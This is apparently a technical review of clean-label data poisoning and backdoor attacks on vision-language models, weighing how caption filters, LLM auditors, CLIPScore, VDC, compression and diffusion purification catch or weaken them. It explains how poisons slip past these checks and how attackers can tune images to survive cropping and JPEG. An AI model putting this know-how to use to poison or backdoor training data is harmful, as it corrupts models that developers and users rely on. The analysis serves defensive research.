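The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 complied with 83.5% of harmful requests under the AntiGPT prompt when its training data included 92 such captions among about 9,200 pairs. It complied with 60.0% when only one caption was poisoned, and with 8.8% when it was tuned on clean captions. With the second prompt, which asks for a detailed answer from a fictional character's point of view, compliance reached only 28.1% with 92 poisoned captions, and a single one had no effect.

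To test filters, Tao and colleagues scored clean and poisoned captions with a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project:

| Captions | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | −2.55 | 7.73 |
| Fictional-character prompt plus description | −2.96 | 1.54 |
| AntiGPT prompt plus description | −4.10 | 0.11 |

Tao and colleagues conclude from the overlap that current models might not detect all the poisons. That claim is modest, and the ranges are compatible with a very good filter. A cut-off just above 1.54 would remove every poison of both kinds, but it would also remove every clean caption that scores below it. We can't tell how many that is from the highest and lowest scores alone. The filter would be useless if most clean captions score near zero, but excellent if nearly all of them score above 2.

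Tao and colleagues also tried a pair-consistency check, the CLIP score, and 78.07% of the poisoned pairs passed the usual cut-off of 0.3. In both tests, they disguised the poison by adding the photograph's true description after the jailbreak prompt. The description helps the pair pass, but it also weakens the attack. In a separate experiment, the disguised version succeeded only 17.1% of the time with AntiGPT and 3.7% with the other prompt, so the filters were tested on a poison that had already lost most of its effectiveness. They report no filter scores for the strong version, whose caption contains no description.

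Their best argument against relying on filters is that even a very accurate one will probably miss a poison if the attacker plants enough of them. If a filter catches each poison with a probability of 99% and the attacker plants 100, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. This is a serious weakness against an attack that can work with one caption.

Still, the reward model had a signal in the text to measure. The highest-scoring poison got 1.54, compared with 7.73 for the highest-scoring clean caption, because a jailbreak prompt is a strange caption for a photograph. The Shadowcast captions contain nothing comparable. One describes a car's instrument panel with its low-fuel light on, which signals the driver to refill. Another describes avocados, tomatoes and zucchini on a wooden table as good sources of fibre and vitamins. Neither contains anything for a toxicity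 classifier to flag, and a reward model would probably rate both highly because they are detailed, polite and correct.

### Language models as auditors

An auditor is a language model that receives a text and written instructions, such as "flag anything that looks like an attempt to manipulate a model", and returns a verdict. Developers can use one to look for poisons with no fixed vocabulary, including political slant, hidden advertising and false claims. Unlike the other two filters, an auditor can also use whatever the defender knows about the attack.

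*Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested six defences that act on the training data against text poisons, including an auditor built on GPT-5.1-mini. In the basic version, the auditor read 1,000 samples, listed suspicious themes and removed the samples that matched them. In the "oracle" version, the researchers gave it a full description of the attack, covering the target, the mechanism, the model that had generated the poisons, and examples of what an undisguised poison would look like. The paper concludes in its subtitle that data poisoning "can survive data-level defences".

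If a defender told the oracle auditor that someone had altered the pixels in some photographs of Joe Biden so that the encoder represents them as Donald Trump, and that all the captions were true, the auditor could find every caption that names Biden. But it could not use the description of the attack to tell which of those captions belong to altered photographs.

### Why changing the image leaves the score unchanged

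Suppose an image x and its altered version x′ share the caption y, and a filter s reads only text. The filter gives both the clean pair (x, y) and the poisoned pair (x′, y) the score s(y), so no change to the pixels can affect the score.

A better text filter, such as a larger auditor, a more accurate toxicity classifier or an average of twenty text scores, would still give both pairs the same result. Some language models answer differently each time they run, but the probability of each verdict is still the same for both pairs. The argument also applies to an auditor that reads all the captions in the dataset together, as the basic one in *Phantom Transfer* does in part, because altering the images doesn't change any of the captions. It no longer applies once the filter receives information derived from the image, such as a second caption that another model has written from the pixels.

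In Jian and Yang's transfer experiment, for example, a text filter that rejected the preference pairs with altered images would also have rejected the harmless pairs with the original images.

### The most that a text-only test can achieve

The comparison above holds the caption fixed. In practice, a filter compares poison captions with the other captions in the dataset, which may differ from them. A short calculation shows how much this difference can help the filter.

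Let P(y) be the probability that a poison caption reads y, and Q(y) the probability that a clean one does. The filter removes a caption y with some probability r(y) between 0 and 1. For most filters this is simply 1 above the cut-off and 0 below it. Recall is the sum of r(y)P(y) over all possible captions, and the false-positive rate is the sum of r(y)Q(y). Subtracting one from the other gives

recall − false-positive rate = Σ r(y) × [P(y) − Q(y)]

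To make this as large as possible, the filter should remove every caption that is more probable among poisons than among clean examples, and nothing else. The sum is then the total amount by which P exceeds Q. Statisticians call this the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when no caption could come from both. So for every text-only test,

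recall − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance

Suppose that 20% of clean captions are about food, 30% about people and 50% about other things, while the shares among poisoned captions are 50%, 30% and 20%. If captions on the same subject are otherwise alike, the distance between the two distributions is 0.3. Removing all the food captions removes 50% of the poisons and 20% of the clean data, a difference of 30 points. Removing the captions about people as well raises those figures to 80% and 50%, so the difference is still 30 points. No filter based only on these captions can achieve a larger difference.

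P and Q describe the processes that produce the captions, not the finished lists. In any finished dataset, a rule that listed the 50 poison captions word for word would catch all 50 with no false positives, but writing that rule requires already knowing which captions belong to the poisons.

When P and Q match, the distance is 0 and recall equals the false-positive rate, so the filter does no better than deleting examples at random, whatever it measures. With 3,500 clean pairs and 50 poisons, a filter that removes 5% of the data will delete about 175 clean pairs and, on average, 2.5 poisons, leaving 47.5. About 8% of the time, it will delete none of the poisons.

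Cutting the poisons from 50 to 10 would mean discarding about 80% of the dataset, including 2,800 clean pairs, and the poisons would still make up the same 1.4% of what remained. On the curve Ge and colleagues measured for Shadowcast, 50 poisons among 3,500 clean examples succeeded about 81% of the time, and 10 among the same 3,500 succeeded about 22% of the time. Ten among 700 has the same proportion of poisons as the first case and the same number as the second, so the curve can't show whether proportion or number matters more.

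The next table applies the bound to the same dataset for several distances. The middle column gives an upper limit on the number of poisons removed, and the last column gives the smallest possible loss of clean data.

| Total variation distance | Most poisons removed (of 50) when 5% of clean pairs go | Fewest clean pairs lost (of 3,500) to get down to 10 poisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2,800 |
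| 0.1 | 7.5 | 2,450 |
| 0.3 | 17.5 | 1,750 |
| 0.5 | 27.5 | 1,050 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 175 |

A real filter will often fall short of these limits. In the food example, a defender who may lose only 5% of the clean data can remove a quarter of the food captions, which catches 12.5% of the poisons, well below the bound of 35%. The bound also assumes that the filter uses P and Q optimally, but a real defender has never seen P.

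### Whether poison captions match clean ones

A text filter's result now depends on how far apart the captions are, and for Shadowcast the distance is not zero. Xu and colleagues instructed a language model to mention "Joe Biden" when it rewrote the poison captions for the Trump-to-Biden attack. For the junk-food attack, the caption had to mention healthy food, explain why it was healthy and, if appropriate, mention protein, essential amino acids, vitamins, fibre and minerals. For the video-game attack, it had to praise the activity's effect on children's physical health and, if appropriate, note that the children were focused and having a great time.

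Such instructions leave traces in the captions. Few honest descriptions of a random web photograph mention essential amino acids, and an attentive auditor might wonder why a salad photo's caption is trying to persuade the reader. A text filter cannot detect what the attacker did to the pixels, but the captions of a clean-label poison may still reveal the attack, depending on how the attacker wrote them.

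Suppose all 50 poisons and 35 of the 3,500 clean captions name Biden. A rule that removes every caption naming him would have a recall of 100% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It does well on both measures, and a defender who knew the target would be wise to use it. But it would stop the attack by removing everything a model could learn about Biden from the dataset, including from the clean examples. Among the 85 captions that name him, the rule's recall and false-positive rate are both 100%.

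The same rule would also delete 50 unaltered photographs of Biden from a news archive if the same language model had written their captions. These deletions would be false positives, but they aren't counted when the dataset contains no such photographs, so the 1% figure makes the rule look better than it is. A fairer test would run the filter on three groups of captions: the poisons, the general clean data, and honest captions on the same subject in the same style. If the filter separates the first group from the second but not from the third, it is detecting the subject rather than the poisoning.

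A defender usually doesn't know which subject to remove. Biden, fuel lights, salads and children's football are all ordinary subjects for a dataset, and a filter that removed every subject someone might misuse would leave very little data. An unusual number of captions on one subject, or an unusually common phrase, is a clue, but the defender can find it only by comparing examples across the dataset.

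An attacker can also make the captions less distinctive with little loss of effectiveness. Li and colleagues tested this with MP-Nav, an attack that resembles Shadowcast but selects its concepts and images more carefully. In its original form, MP-Nav succeeded 94.3% of the time on an undefended model. When they spread the poisons over two, four or eight alternative wordings of the target text, the success rate did not fall, at 95.4%, 95.4% and 95.1% respectively.

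Guo and colleagues' backdoor keeps the captions of existing pairs word for word, so each poison caption was a clean caption before the attack. If the attacker picks pairs at random, P and Q are identical and the bound is zero. If the attacker needs pairs about one subject, P and Q differ only because of that choice.

### The nearest thing to a direct test

None of the papers discussed here reports running a perplexity filter, a toxicity classifier or a text-only language-model auditor on clean-label poisons for vision-language models. Xu and colleagues tested no defences and named this as a limitation. Li and colleagues compared TraceGuard with ten other defences, none of which scores text alone.

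Li and colleagues measured two properties of captions that involve no images. Text density reflects how close a caption's embedding is to those of the most similar captions. Phrase frequency is the share of examples that contain whichever short phrase from the caption is most common in the dataset. Both depend on the rest of the dataset, so they are not strictly text-side filters, but they give a text-only method more information than perplexity or a toxicity score does.

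Each cut-off was set so that 5% of clean captions would exceed it. Random deletion at that rate would remove about 5% of the poisons.

| Measure | Shadowcast poisons caught | MP-Nav poisons caught |
|---|---|---|
| Text density | 0% | 0% |
| Phrase frequency | 2% | 0% |

Both measures did worse than chance at detecting the poisons, against attacks that succeeded 97.2% and 94.3% of the time. The poisoned captions differed from the clean ones, but in the opposite direction from the one each test treats as suspicious. The typical Shadowcast caption differed from the typical clean one by one interquartile range of the clean data on text density, and by 1.77 interquartile ranges on phrase frequency.

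A defender could reverse the tests to flag scores at the opposite end. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, the reversed density test would catch about 38% of the Shadowcast poisons at the same 5% false-positive rate. That would leave 31 of 50, and on Ge and colleagues' curve 30 poisons still succeed 73% of the time. The reversed frequency test would catch about 77%, leaving 11 or 12, for which the curve gives a success rate between 22% and 49%. These are rough estimates, since nobody has run the reversed tests and phrase frequencies may not follow a bell curve.

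The defender would also have to know in advance which end of the score range to flag. Filters ordinarily treat a recurring phrase as suspicious, and in the same experiments this caught every poison from a backdoor with a repeated trigger word. The Shadowcast captions, however, shared fewer stock phrases than the clean ones. The rewriting model varied its openings, with "The photo depicts" in one caption and "The picture showcases" in another. An attacker who learned that the defender was flagging captions with few stock phrases could add the dataset's most common opening to every poison caption without changing the images.

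## How checks that compare each image with its own text have performed

A text-side filter fails against pixel poisons because it never receives the image. The natural fix is to give it the image so it can test whether the picture and text match. Researchers have tried two such checks against clean-label poisons: CLIPScore, which was originally a way to grade captions, and VDC, which was originally a way to find wrong labels.

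### Scoring the match with CLIP

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, wanted to grade machine-written captions without collecting human-written ones for comparison. Their method uses CLIP, whose image encoder turns the picture into 512 numbers. The text encoder does the same for the caption, after the program has put the words "A photo depicts" in front of it. The score is then

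CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cosine similarity, 0)

Cosine similarity can in theory reach 1, but Hessel and colleagues generally saw values between about 0 and 0.4, so the factor of 2.5 stretches that range to 0 to 1. The stretching doesn't change the order of the pairs, so a filter can use the plain cosine. It removes every pair below a cut-off, which may be a fixed value or one set to discard a chosen share of the data. The check takes little compute. One consumer graphics card scored about 4,000 pairs a minute, fast enough to get through cc-sbu-align in under a minute.

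The score is surprisingly sensitive to small errors for a single number. Hessel and colleagues tested it on photographs that each had two captions, a true one and a copy with one noun phrase swapped, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". The true caption scored higher 87.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A filter's task is harder than that, because it receives only one caption per photograph and has to compare that pair's score with the scores of other pairs. Suppose swapping the noun lowers the cosine similarity from 0.31 to 0.28. Comparing the two scores would identify the true caption, but a filter with a cut-off of 0.2 passes either one. Hessel and colleagues also found CLIPScore relatively weak on news captions, which depend on knowledge of the context, and a caption that names a politician at a podium is much like a news caption.

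### Questioning the image

*VDC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a more elaborate check, the Versatile Data Cleanser. It generates questions from the text, has a vision-language model answer them from the image, and compares those answers with the ones the text implies.

VDC is designed for image classification, where the text is a one-word label. For each label, it uses two general questions, such as a request to describe the image briefly, and four or six specific ones, which ChatGPT writes. One specific question for the label "airplane" is "Is the object in the image designed for flying in the air?" InstructBLIP, an open VLM, answers all the questions from the image. A program checks the yes-or-no answers by looking for the word "yes" or "no", and ChatGPT judges whether the general descriptions fit the label. The example's score is the share of answers that agree with the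 label, and VDC removes the example if the score is below 0.5.

VDC worked very well on the poisons it was made for. Zhu and colleagues tested it on six backdoor attacks, three with visible triggers and three with invisible ones, all of which also changed the image's label to the attacker's target. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures, VDC caught 99.91% of the poisons on average and removed 2.75% of the clean images. Training on the remaining images cut the average attack success rate from 98.0% to 1.6%. On a set of ten dog breeds, where a wrong label can name a similar breed, VDC caught 98.68% of the poisons and removed 4.12% of the clean images.

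Invisible triggers did not hide poisoned images from VDC, because it checks whether an image matches its label and does not look for triggers. A cat with a faint pattern over it is still recognisably a cat, so the label "dog" is still wrong. But when the label is right, there is no mismatch to detect. Zhu and colleagues list this among the method's limitations, calling VDC inappropriate for clean-label backdoor attacks.

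### What happened on truthful pairs

Li and colleagues ran both checks on 19 poisoned datasets while testing their own filter, TraceGuard. They ran each filter without any information about which examples were poisoned, then counted what it removed. Three of the attacks are clean-label attacks on vision-language models: Shadowcast, CBV and MP-Nav.

*MP-Nav* (Zhang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2025) presents an add-on for attacks such as Shadowcast rather than a new way of altering pixels. The researchers noticed that earlier attackers chose their concepts and images at random, and that the many harmless examples in a dataset could dilute the resulting poisons until they failed. MP-Nav instead selects two concepts with similar meanings, then individual images that can robustly carry the poison. The paper's plain-language summary gives the example of a model that learns to confuse one type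 of medicine with another.

Similar concepts probably help because their embeddings start closer together, so the same pixel budget covers more of the distance. The gain seems large. The percentages that Li and colleagues report are consistent with a set of only 20 MP-Nav poisons, which succeeded 94.3% of the time. On the curve that Ge and colleagues measured, 20 ordinary Shadowcast poisons succeeded about 49% of the time, although the two studies may differ in other ways.

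| Attack | CLIPScore: poisons removed | CLIPScore: clean removed | VDC: poisons removed | VDC: clean removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowcast | 0% | 5.18% | 14% | 23.41% |
| MP-Nav | 0% | 5.09% | 0% | 23.41% |
| CBV | 7.6% | 4.91% | 8.0% | 10.59% |

In five of the six comparisons, including VDC on Shadowcast, the check removed a smaller share of the poisons than of the clean data, so deleting the same number of examples at random would have removed more poisons.

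Some of these gaps could be due to chance, because the poison sets are small. The reported percentages suggest about 100 poisons for Shadowcast, 20 for MP-Nav and 250 for CBV. CLIPScore caught none of the MP-Nav poisons, but random deletion at the same 5.09% rate would also miss all 20 about 35% of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for the other two zeros, VDC on MP-Nav and CLIPScore on Shadowcast, since random deletion at the same rates would produce each only about 0.5% of the time. These estimates assume each poison is caught or missed independently, but poisons that share a subject and a captioning model tend to pass or fail together, so the true odds of a chance result are higher.

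The CBV row deserves the least weight because it comes from the rerun in which the attack barely worked even without a filter. Poisons that teach the model almost nothing may also match their captions better or worse than working poisons do. The reproductions of the other two attacks clearly worked, but every figure in the table comes from a single paper whose main purpose was to show that a rival method does better.

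### Attack success after filtering

Li and colleagues then trained models on the filtered data. Shadowcast's success rate fell only from 97.2% to 97.0% after either check. The rates for this attack are all consistent with a test of 600 answers. If that was the number, each filter changed the outcome of one answer.

CLIPScore removed none of the MP-Nav poisons, but filtering with it still lowered the attack's success by 12.7 points, from 94.3% to 81.7%. VDC lowered it by less than a point. Li and colleagues also ran a control in which they kept every poison and deleted clean examples at random, about 5% of the dataset. Success fell even further, to 76.0%. With only 20 poisoned examples, the attack's success apparently depends on which clean examples accompany them, so a filter can lower it without detecting any poisons. Each result comes from a single training run, so the sizes of the drops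 are rough. In the same control on Shadowcast, which uses a larger poison set, success was 98.2%.

For CBV, the rate rose slightly after filtering with VDC, from 4.4% to 5.2%, and CLIPScore made no difference. Neither result is strong evidence about the filters because the attack was so weak.

### The same checks on mismatched poisons

These failures would be uninteresting if the checks failed on everything. They don't, as the dirty-label attacks in the same experiments show.

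| Attack | CLIPScore: poisons removed | CLIPScore: clean removed | VDC: poisons removed | VDC: clean removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Poisoning | 100% | 4.82% | 32.0% | 31.01% |
| Patch Backdoor | 97.4% | 4.55% | 98.4% | 31.01% |
| MM-Poison | 99.7% | 4.74% | 99.2% | 10.05% |
| BadSem | 13.2% | 4.67% | 32.4% | 10.65% |
| TokenSwap | 6.3% | 3.87% | 18.9% | 15.80% |

Targeted Poisoning pairs images of one thing with captions about another. CLIPScore flagged every such pair, and the attack's success rate fell from 100% to zero after training on the filtered data. CLIPScore also removed about 5% of the clean data, a similar share to the Shadowcast test, so a stricter cut-off doesn't explain the difference in recall between the two attacks. Patch Backdoor and MM-Poison also pair images with text that doesn't describe them, and CLIPScore flagged nearly all of their poisons.

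The last two rows show that false text is not always easy to find. BadSem relies on a mismatch in meaning between image and text, and TokenSwap interferes with how a model describes the relations between objects. In such attacks, most of the words can fit the picture while one detail is wrong. CLIPScore caught few of them, which is expected because it gives the whole caption a single score and compares that score with a cut-off.

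VDC was designed to find gross mismatches like those in Targeted Poisoning, yet it removed 32% of the poisons and 31% of the clean pairs, no better than random deletion. It also rejected far more clean data in these experiments than in its designers' own. This may be partly because VDC's questions were written for one-word labels. Web captions may be vague or have little to do with their images, so some of the "clean" pairs that VDC rejected may have had bad captions. This explanation is weaker for cc-sbu-align, where people had checked the descriptions by hand. But those descriptions are long, and each extra detail gives InstructBLIP another chance to answer wrongly.

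So VDC's failure on Shadowcast is, by itself, weak evidence that clean-label poisons evade question-based checks in general. A version built for long captions and using a stronger model to answer the questions might remove far fewer clean pairs. Whether it would also catch more poisons depends on what the answering model extracts from the altered image.

### When the alteration does not affect the checker

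A person who looks at the images and captions that Xu and colleagues made will see that they match. A check that represents the altered photograph as a person perceives it will therefore pass the pair, and a more accurate check of this kind will pass it more reliably.

If the alteration to the Biden photograph doesn't affect the checker, the altered photograph and its caption score about the same as the original photograph with that caption. The check therefore treats the poison the same way as the clean pair from which the attacker made it, and its recall equals the rate at which it wrongly removes clean pairs of that kind.

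Recall can fall below the overall false-positive rate because clean pairs of the kind an attacker picks may be easier to verify than the average pair in the dataset. A VLM wrote Shadowcast's captions from the photographs they accompany, so another VLM can probably answer questions drawn from those captions correctly. If VDC wrongly rejects 23% of all clean pairs but only 14% of single-subject ones, it will reject 14% of the poisons that resemble single-subject pairs without detecting any tampering.

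Li and colleagues make a related argument about every method that judges image-text pairs one at a time. They say that a poisoning attack works through the combined effect of its examples on training, and that how well each image matches its text does not limit that effect.

### When the alteration also fools the checker

The alteration may also work on the checker's own image encoder. If that encoder is the one the attacker targeted, or a similar one, s(p, y) will be closer to s(t, y), the score of the Trump photograph t with a caption about Biden. That pair is mismatched, so the check may flag the poisoned pair. The checker's vulnerability to the attack would then help it detect the poison, because it would encode the image incorrectly in the same way as the victim model, and the caption would not match that encoding.

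There is some reason to expect that the poisons would partly fool VDC. Its usual answering model, InstructBLIP, is one of the two models that Xu and colleagues used to make poisons that also worked on LLaVA-1.5, so alterations can carry over at least from InstructBLIP to LLaVA-1.5. They were weaker after the transfer, though, and a checker that is only slightly fooled may still give a passing score.

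VDC may keep a poisoned pair even when the image completely fools the model that answers its questions. Suppose VDC draws eight questions from the Biden caption: whether the picture shows a man, a suit, a tie, a podium, a microphone and a speech, whether the man is Joe Biden, and whether he is a Democrat. If InstructBLIP answers as though it had a photograph of Trump speaking at a rally, six of the eight answers still agree with the caption, so the pair scores 0.75 and stays in the dataset. VDC would be more likely to catch the video-game attack. Its captions praise children for playing football, and a fooled model would answer questions about grass, a ball and running as though the image showed a child on a sofa with a controller, so more of its answers would contradict the caption.

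MP-Nav favors original and destination concepts that are similar, which should help the attacker here as well. The closer the two concepts are, the more of the caption remains true when the checker misidentifies one as the other.

### Which case the numbers suggest

The results for Shadowcast and MP-Nav are consistent with the image alterations having little or no effect on the checker. If the alterations had strongly fooled the checker and made the images clearly mismatch their text, recall should have risen above the false-positive rate, but it never did for these attacks. This is an inference, because Li and colleagues measured what the filters removed, not how the filters' encoders represented the altered images.

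In a second experiment, they compared CLIP scores for clean pairs and successful poisons and found a hint of a small effect. The typical Shadowcast pair scored closer to the suspicious end than the typical clean pair, by 0.55 interquartile ranges of the clean scores. Yet a cut-off that would flag 5% of clean pairs flagged only 2% of the poisons. If both groups had followed bell curves of equal width, a shift of that size would have put about 18% of the poisons past the cut-off. The poison scores must therefore have been bunched together, slightly worse than the typical clean score but seldom bad. The altered pixels could have caused the shift, but so could the captions, since a sentence about vitamins describes nothing that CLIP can match to a salad.

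This second experiment should be treated with caution. In it, only 2% of poisons from BadCLIP, another attack in the study, crossed the cut-off, while in the main comparison CLIPScore filtering removed 97.7% of them. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the poisons or the scoring differed.

If being fooled by an image can make a CLIP checker flag it, CBV should show the effect most clearly. Guo and colleagues used CLIP both to steer their poison images and to find the trigger, a faint pattern that lowers CLIP's similarity between pictures and their true captions. CLIPScore measures that same similarity. In the three clean-label tests, CLIPScore beat chance only on CBV, where it removed 7.6% of poisons and 4.9% of clean pairs. That is about 19 poisons, where random deletion would average 12, and the reproduction of the attack barely worked, so the result is only weak evidence for the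 effect.

A simple, direct test would score each poison caption against three images: the altered image, the unaltered original, and a photograph of the concept that the attacker wants misread. The checker is unaffected if the altered image scores like the original, and fooled if it scores like the third image. None of the studies discussed here reports this comparison.

A checker that is vulnerable to the poison could therefore help detect it. A developer could run the consistency check with the victim model's own encoder, or ask the victim model before tuning to name the person in each photograph, and compare the answer with the caption. An attacker can't easily avoid this, because the poison works by making the embedding of p resemble Trump's. The check would be most useful where the two concepts have little in common. It would also depend on someone trusting the flag, because a reviewer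 who opened the flagged pair would find a photograph of Biden with an accurate description of Biden, and could easily put it back as a false alarm.

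## What inspecting or altering the image can reveal

A reviewer can't see the alteration in a poisoned photograph, but a program might be able to measure it. A developer could also try to make the alteration harmless by changing every image slightly before training. Both approaches use only the image, so a truthful caption doesn't help the attacker evade them.

### The size of the signal

Shadowcast and DPOison-VL both let each pixel value move by at most 8 steps out of 255. Two related measures summarise how far an altered image p is from its original b. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared difference. For n pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1,

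RMSE = √( [(p₁ − b₁)² + … + (pₙ − bₙ)²] / n )

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the same quantity in decibels:

PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(1 / RMSE)

A higher PSNR means a smaller difference, and halving the RMSE adds about 6 dB. Jian and Yang report an RMSE of about 0.019 for their poison images, which is just under 5 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, and a PSNR of about 34 dB.

If every value had moved by the full 8 steps, the RMSE would be 0.031 and the PSNR 30 dB. Random noise spread evenly between −8 and +8 steps would give about 0.018 and 35 dB, almost the same as the poisons, but such noise didn't teach Jian and Yang's model anything false. A defender therefore can't use the amount of distortion to determine whether an image is harmful, because the harm depends on the pattern.

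A defender can't calculate either measure, because both require the original image. A pixel-level test has to estimate from the altered image alone how much of its fine variation the poisoning added. Grass, fabric, camera noise and ordinary compression also produce fine variation.

JPEG, the usual format for photographs on the web, divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It converts each block into 64 coefficients, which measure the strength of patterns ranging from smooth to very fine, and rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a step size. Rounding to multiples of 17, for example, typically produces an error of 17/√12, or about 4.9. The conversion preserves total squared error, so if every coefficient had an error of that size, the pixel values would also have an RMSE of about 4.9, the same as the poisons.

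The sample table for brightness in the JPEG standard has step sizes from 10 to 121, which software scales to set the quality. Actual errors are often smaller than these step sizes suggest, because many coefficients in smooth areas are already near zero and lose little when rounded. Still, compression can easily leave errors about as large as the attacker's changes. A test that flagged every image with this much unexplained noise would flag many clean photographs.

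A classifier could instead learn to recognise the patterns that attacks leave. It would need examples of poisons, and might miss those made with a different method or encoder. None of the studies discussed here reports such a test.

### How altering an image could break a poison

A developer who disturbs the many tiny contributions that add up inside the encoder may weaken the poison without knowing which images contain it.

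JPEG compression can erase the faintest parts of the attacker's pattern but strengthen a few others. Suppose a coefficient is 0 in the original photograph and the pattern raises it to 6. With a step size of 17, JPEG rounds it back to 0. If the pattern raises it to 10 instead, JPEG rounds it to 17, which makes the change larger.

Cropping and resizing change where each pixel lands. Many vision encoders divide the image into fixed squares, often 14 or 16 pixels wide, and a crop can move every altered pixel to a different place within its square. Shrinking an image also averages neighbouring pixels, so an increase in one pixel's value may cancel out a decrease in the next.

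Diffusion purification uses an image generator. It first mixes the image with random noise:

noisy image = √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise

Lowering a from 1 towards 0 makes the noise stronger. A diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. If the noise is much stronger than the attacker's pattern, the model has little information to rebuild that pattern from, so it fills in details typical of natural pictures.

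The same noise also hides genuine faint details, so a purified face may no longer look quite like the person. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) tries to limit this damage by finding the least noise that works for each image. That method protects a trained model from adversarial images that users submit, but a developer could in principle apply it to training data.

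The relevant measures for these treatments are how often the attack works after training and how much the treatment harms the model's ordinary performance. Poison recall and the false-positive rate don't apply because these treatments don't remove any examples.

### Compression and cropping

Xu and colleagues compressed all their training images with JPEG before tuning LLaVA-1.5 on data containing Shadowcast poisons. The attack still worked on three of the four tasks. In a separate test, they randomly resized and cropped the images during training, and the attack still worked on all four.

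The attacker in these first tests had not prepared for either treatment. An attacker who expects one can include it in the search for the altered image. Write T for a random crop or another treatment. The attacker then looks for the p that solves

minimise the average of ‖F(T(p)) − F(t)‖ over many choices of T

within the same pixel budget, where F is the encoder and t the photograph whose embedding the attacker wants to match. In practice, the program applies a new random crop at each step of the search.

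Making poisons that survive JPEG compression takes an extra step. JPEG rounds values, and rounding usually gives the same result after a very small change to a pixel, so the program making the poisons can't calculate which changes would help. Xu and colleagues replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation while they made the poisons, which raised the success rate under real JPEG compression in most of their tests. Preparing the poisons for cropping also helped against cropping.

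Preparation requires extra computing from the attacker, but the starting amount is small. Making an ordinary Shadowcast image took an average of 86 seconds on one workstation graphics card, so 50 images would take about 72 minutes.

Jian and Yang tested similar treatments on preference data for Qwen3-VL-2B, with poison rates from 1% to 8%. In one test, they randomly either resized or cropped each poisoned image before training. The Trump-to-Biden attack still succeeded about 90% of the time with 3% poison, and the traffic-light attack reached a similar rate with 4%.

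Results varied more under JPEG compression. The Trump-to-Biden attack remained strong at moderate poison rates, and the traffic-light attack often succeeded but needed more poisons. The car-colour attack stayed weak even at the higher rates.

Jian and Yang suggest that the car images rely on patterns that don't survive the loss of fine detail. The subject may also matter, because JPEG usually stores colour more coarsely than brightness, and an attack on a car's colour has little else to work with. The attacks on traffic lights and faces can also use the position of the lit lamp or the shape of the face. This is only a possible explanation, and the car attack was already the weakest of the three without compression.

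Jian and Yang treated only the poisoned images, which a real developer couldn't do without already knowing which images were poisoned. Their test therefore doesn't show what happens to a model when its clean training images lose detail too. Their attack method also doesn't simulate cropping or compression while it designs the pixels, and an attack that did might have done better on the cars.

Most of these attacks still worked after the treatments but needed more poisons. A developer might still compress or crop images as an easy precaution, particularly if attackers can add only a few examples.

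### Diffusion purification on training photographs

The closest test of diffusion purification on training data comes from research with the opposite purpose. *DP²-VL* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to protect photographs that people post online. Someone who collects these photographs can fine-tune a VLM to recognise the person and reveal private facts, such as their partner's identity or which car they own. The protection alters each photograph by up to 8 steps out of 255, so that a model trained on it doesn't learn to recognise the person in ordinary photographs.

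Miao and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on photographs paired with text that identified the people in them. They then measured how often the model identified the same people in new photographs. The table gives results for simple requests to describe the image.

| Training photographs | New photographs in which the model identified the person |
|---|---|
| Unprotected | 94.0% |
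| Protected | 2.1% |
| Protected, then JPEG at quality 75 | 16.5% |
| Protected, then JPEG at quality 50 | 24.4% |
| Protected, then diffusion purification, 100 steps | 28.2% |
| Protected, then diffusion purification, 250 steps | 22.3% |

Stronger JPEG compression undid more of the protection than mild compression, and 100 steps of diffusion undid slightly more. Even then, the model identified people far less often than after training on unprotected photographs. Using 250 steps instead of 100 made identification worse. Miao and colleagues suggest this may be because heavy purification also removes facial details.

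Some of the gap between 28.2% and 94.0% may therefore come from damage to the photographs rather than from protection that survived purification. Training on unprotected photographs purified the same way would help separate the two causes, but the published results don't include that comparison.

Blurring seemed to work even better than diffusion, with 32.4% identification after a strong blur. But Miao and colleagues found that models trained on heavily blurred photographs tended to repeat the same private information whatever image they received, so they would be right about some photographs without recognising anyone.

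These results don't directly show how purification would affect Shadowcast, because the protective change pushes a photograph's embedding away from its normal position, while Shadowcast moves it to a chosen one. But both methods rely on faint pixel changes that act on the same kind of encoder, and the test suggests that purification may weaken such changes without removing their effect on training.

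Purification may work less well against the CBV backdoor. Guo and colleagues generate its poison images with a diffusion model and set no limit on pixel changes, so the alteration can be part of a picture typical of such a model's natural-looking output, rather than faint noise added on top. A purifier that adds a little noise and then removes it may therefore leave the alteration in place, although this too needs testing.

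### Measuring how far an embedding moves

A developer could use purification to detect poisons as well as to weaken them. Let g(x) be the purified version of an image x. The test computes both embeddings and measures the distance between them:

movement = ‖F(x) − F(g(x))‖

Purification should change a clean photograph's embedding only a little. A Shadowcast image made from a Biden photograph starts with an embedding close to that of a Trump photograph. If purification removes the attacker's pattern, the embedding should move back towards that of the Biden photograph.

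The distances involved set a minimum for this movement. With b as the original Biden photograph, t as the Trump photograph and p as the poison,

movement ≥ ‖F(t) − F(b)‖ − ‖F(p) − F(t)‖ − ‖F(g(p)) − F(b)‖

The right-hand side is the distance between the embeddings of the two real photographs, minus the distances by which the attacker missed the Trump embedding and purification missed the Biden one. If these three distances are 10, 1 and 3, purification moves the poison's embedding by at least 6. If purification rarely moves a clean photograph's embedding by more than 4, a cut-off of 5 would catch the poison with few false positives.

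The test measures less movement when the two concepts are similar, as in MP-Nav, because the first distance is then small. DPOison-VL may also produce less movement because it doesn't try to match another photograph's embedding.

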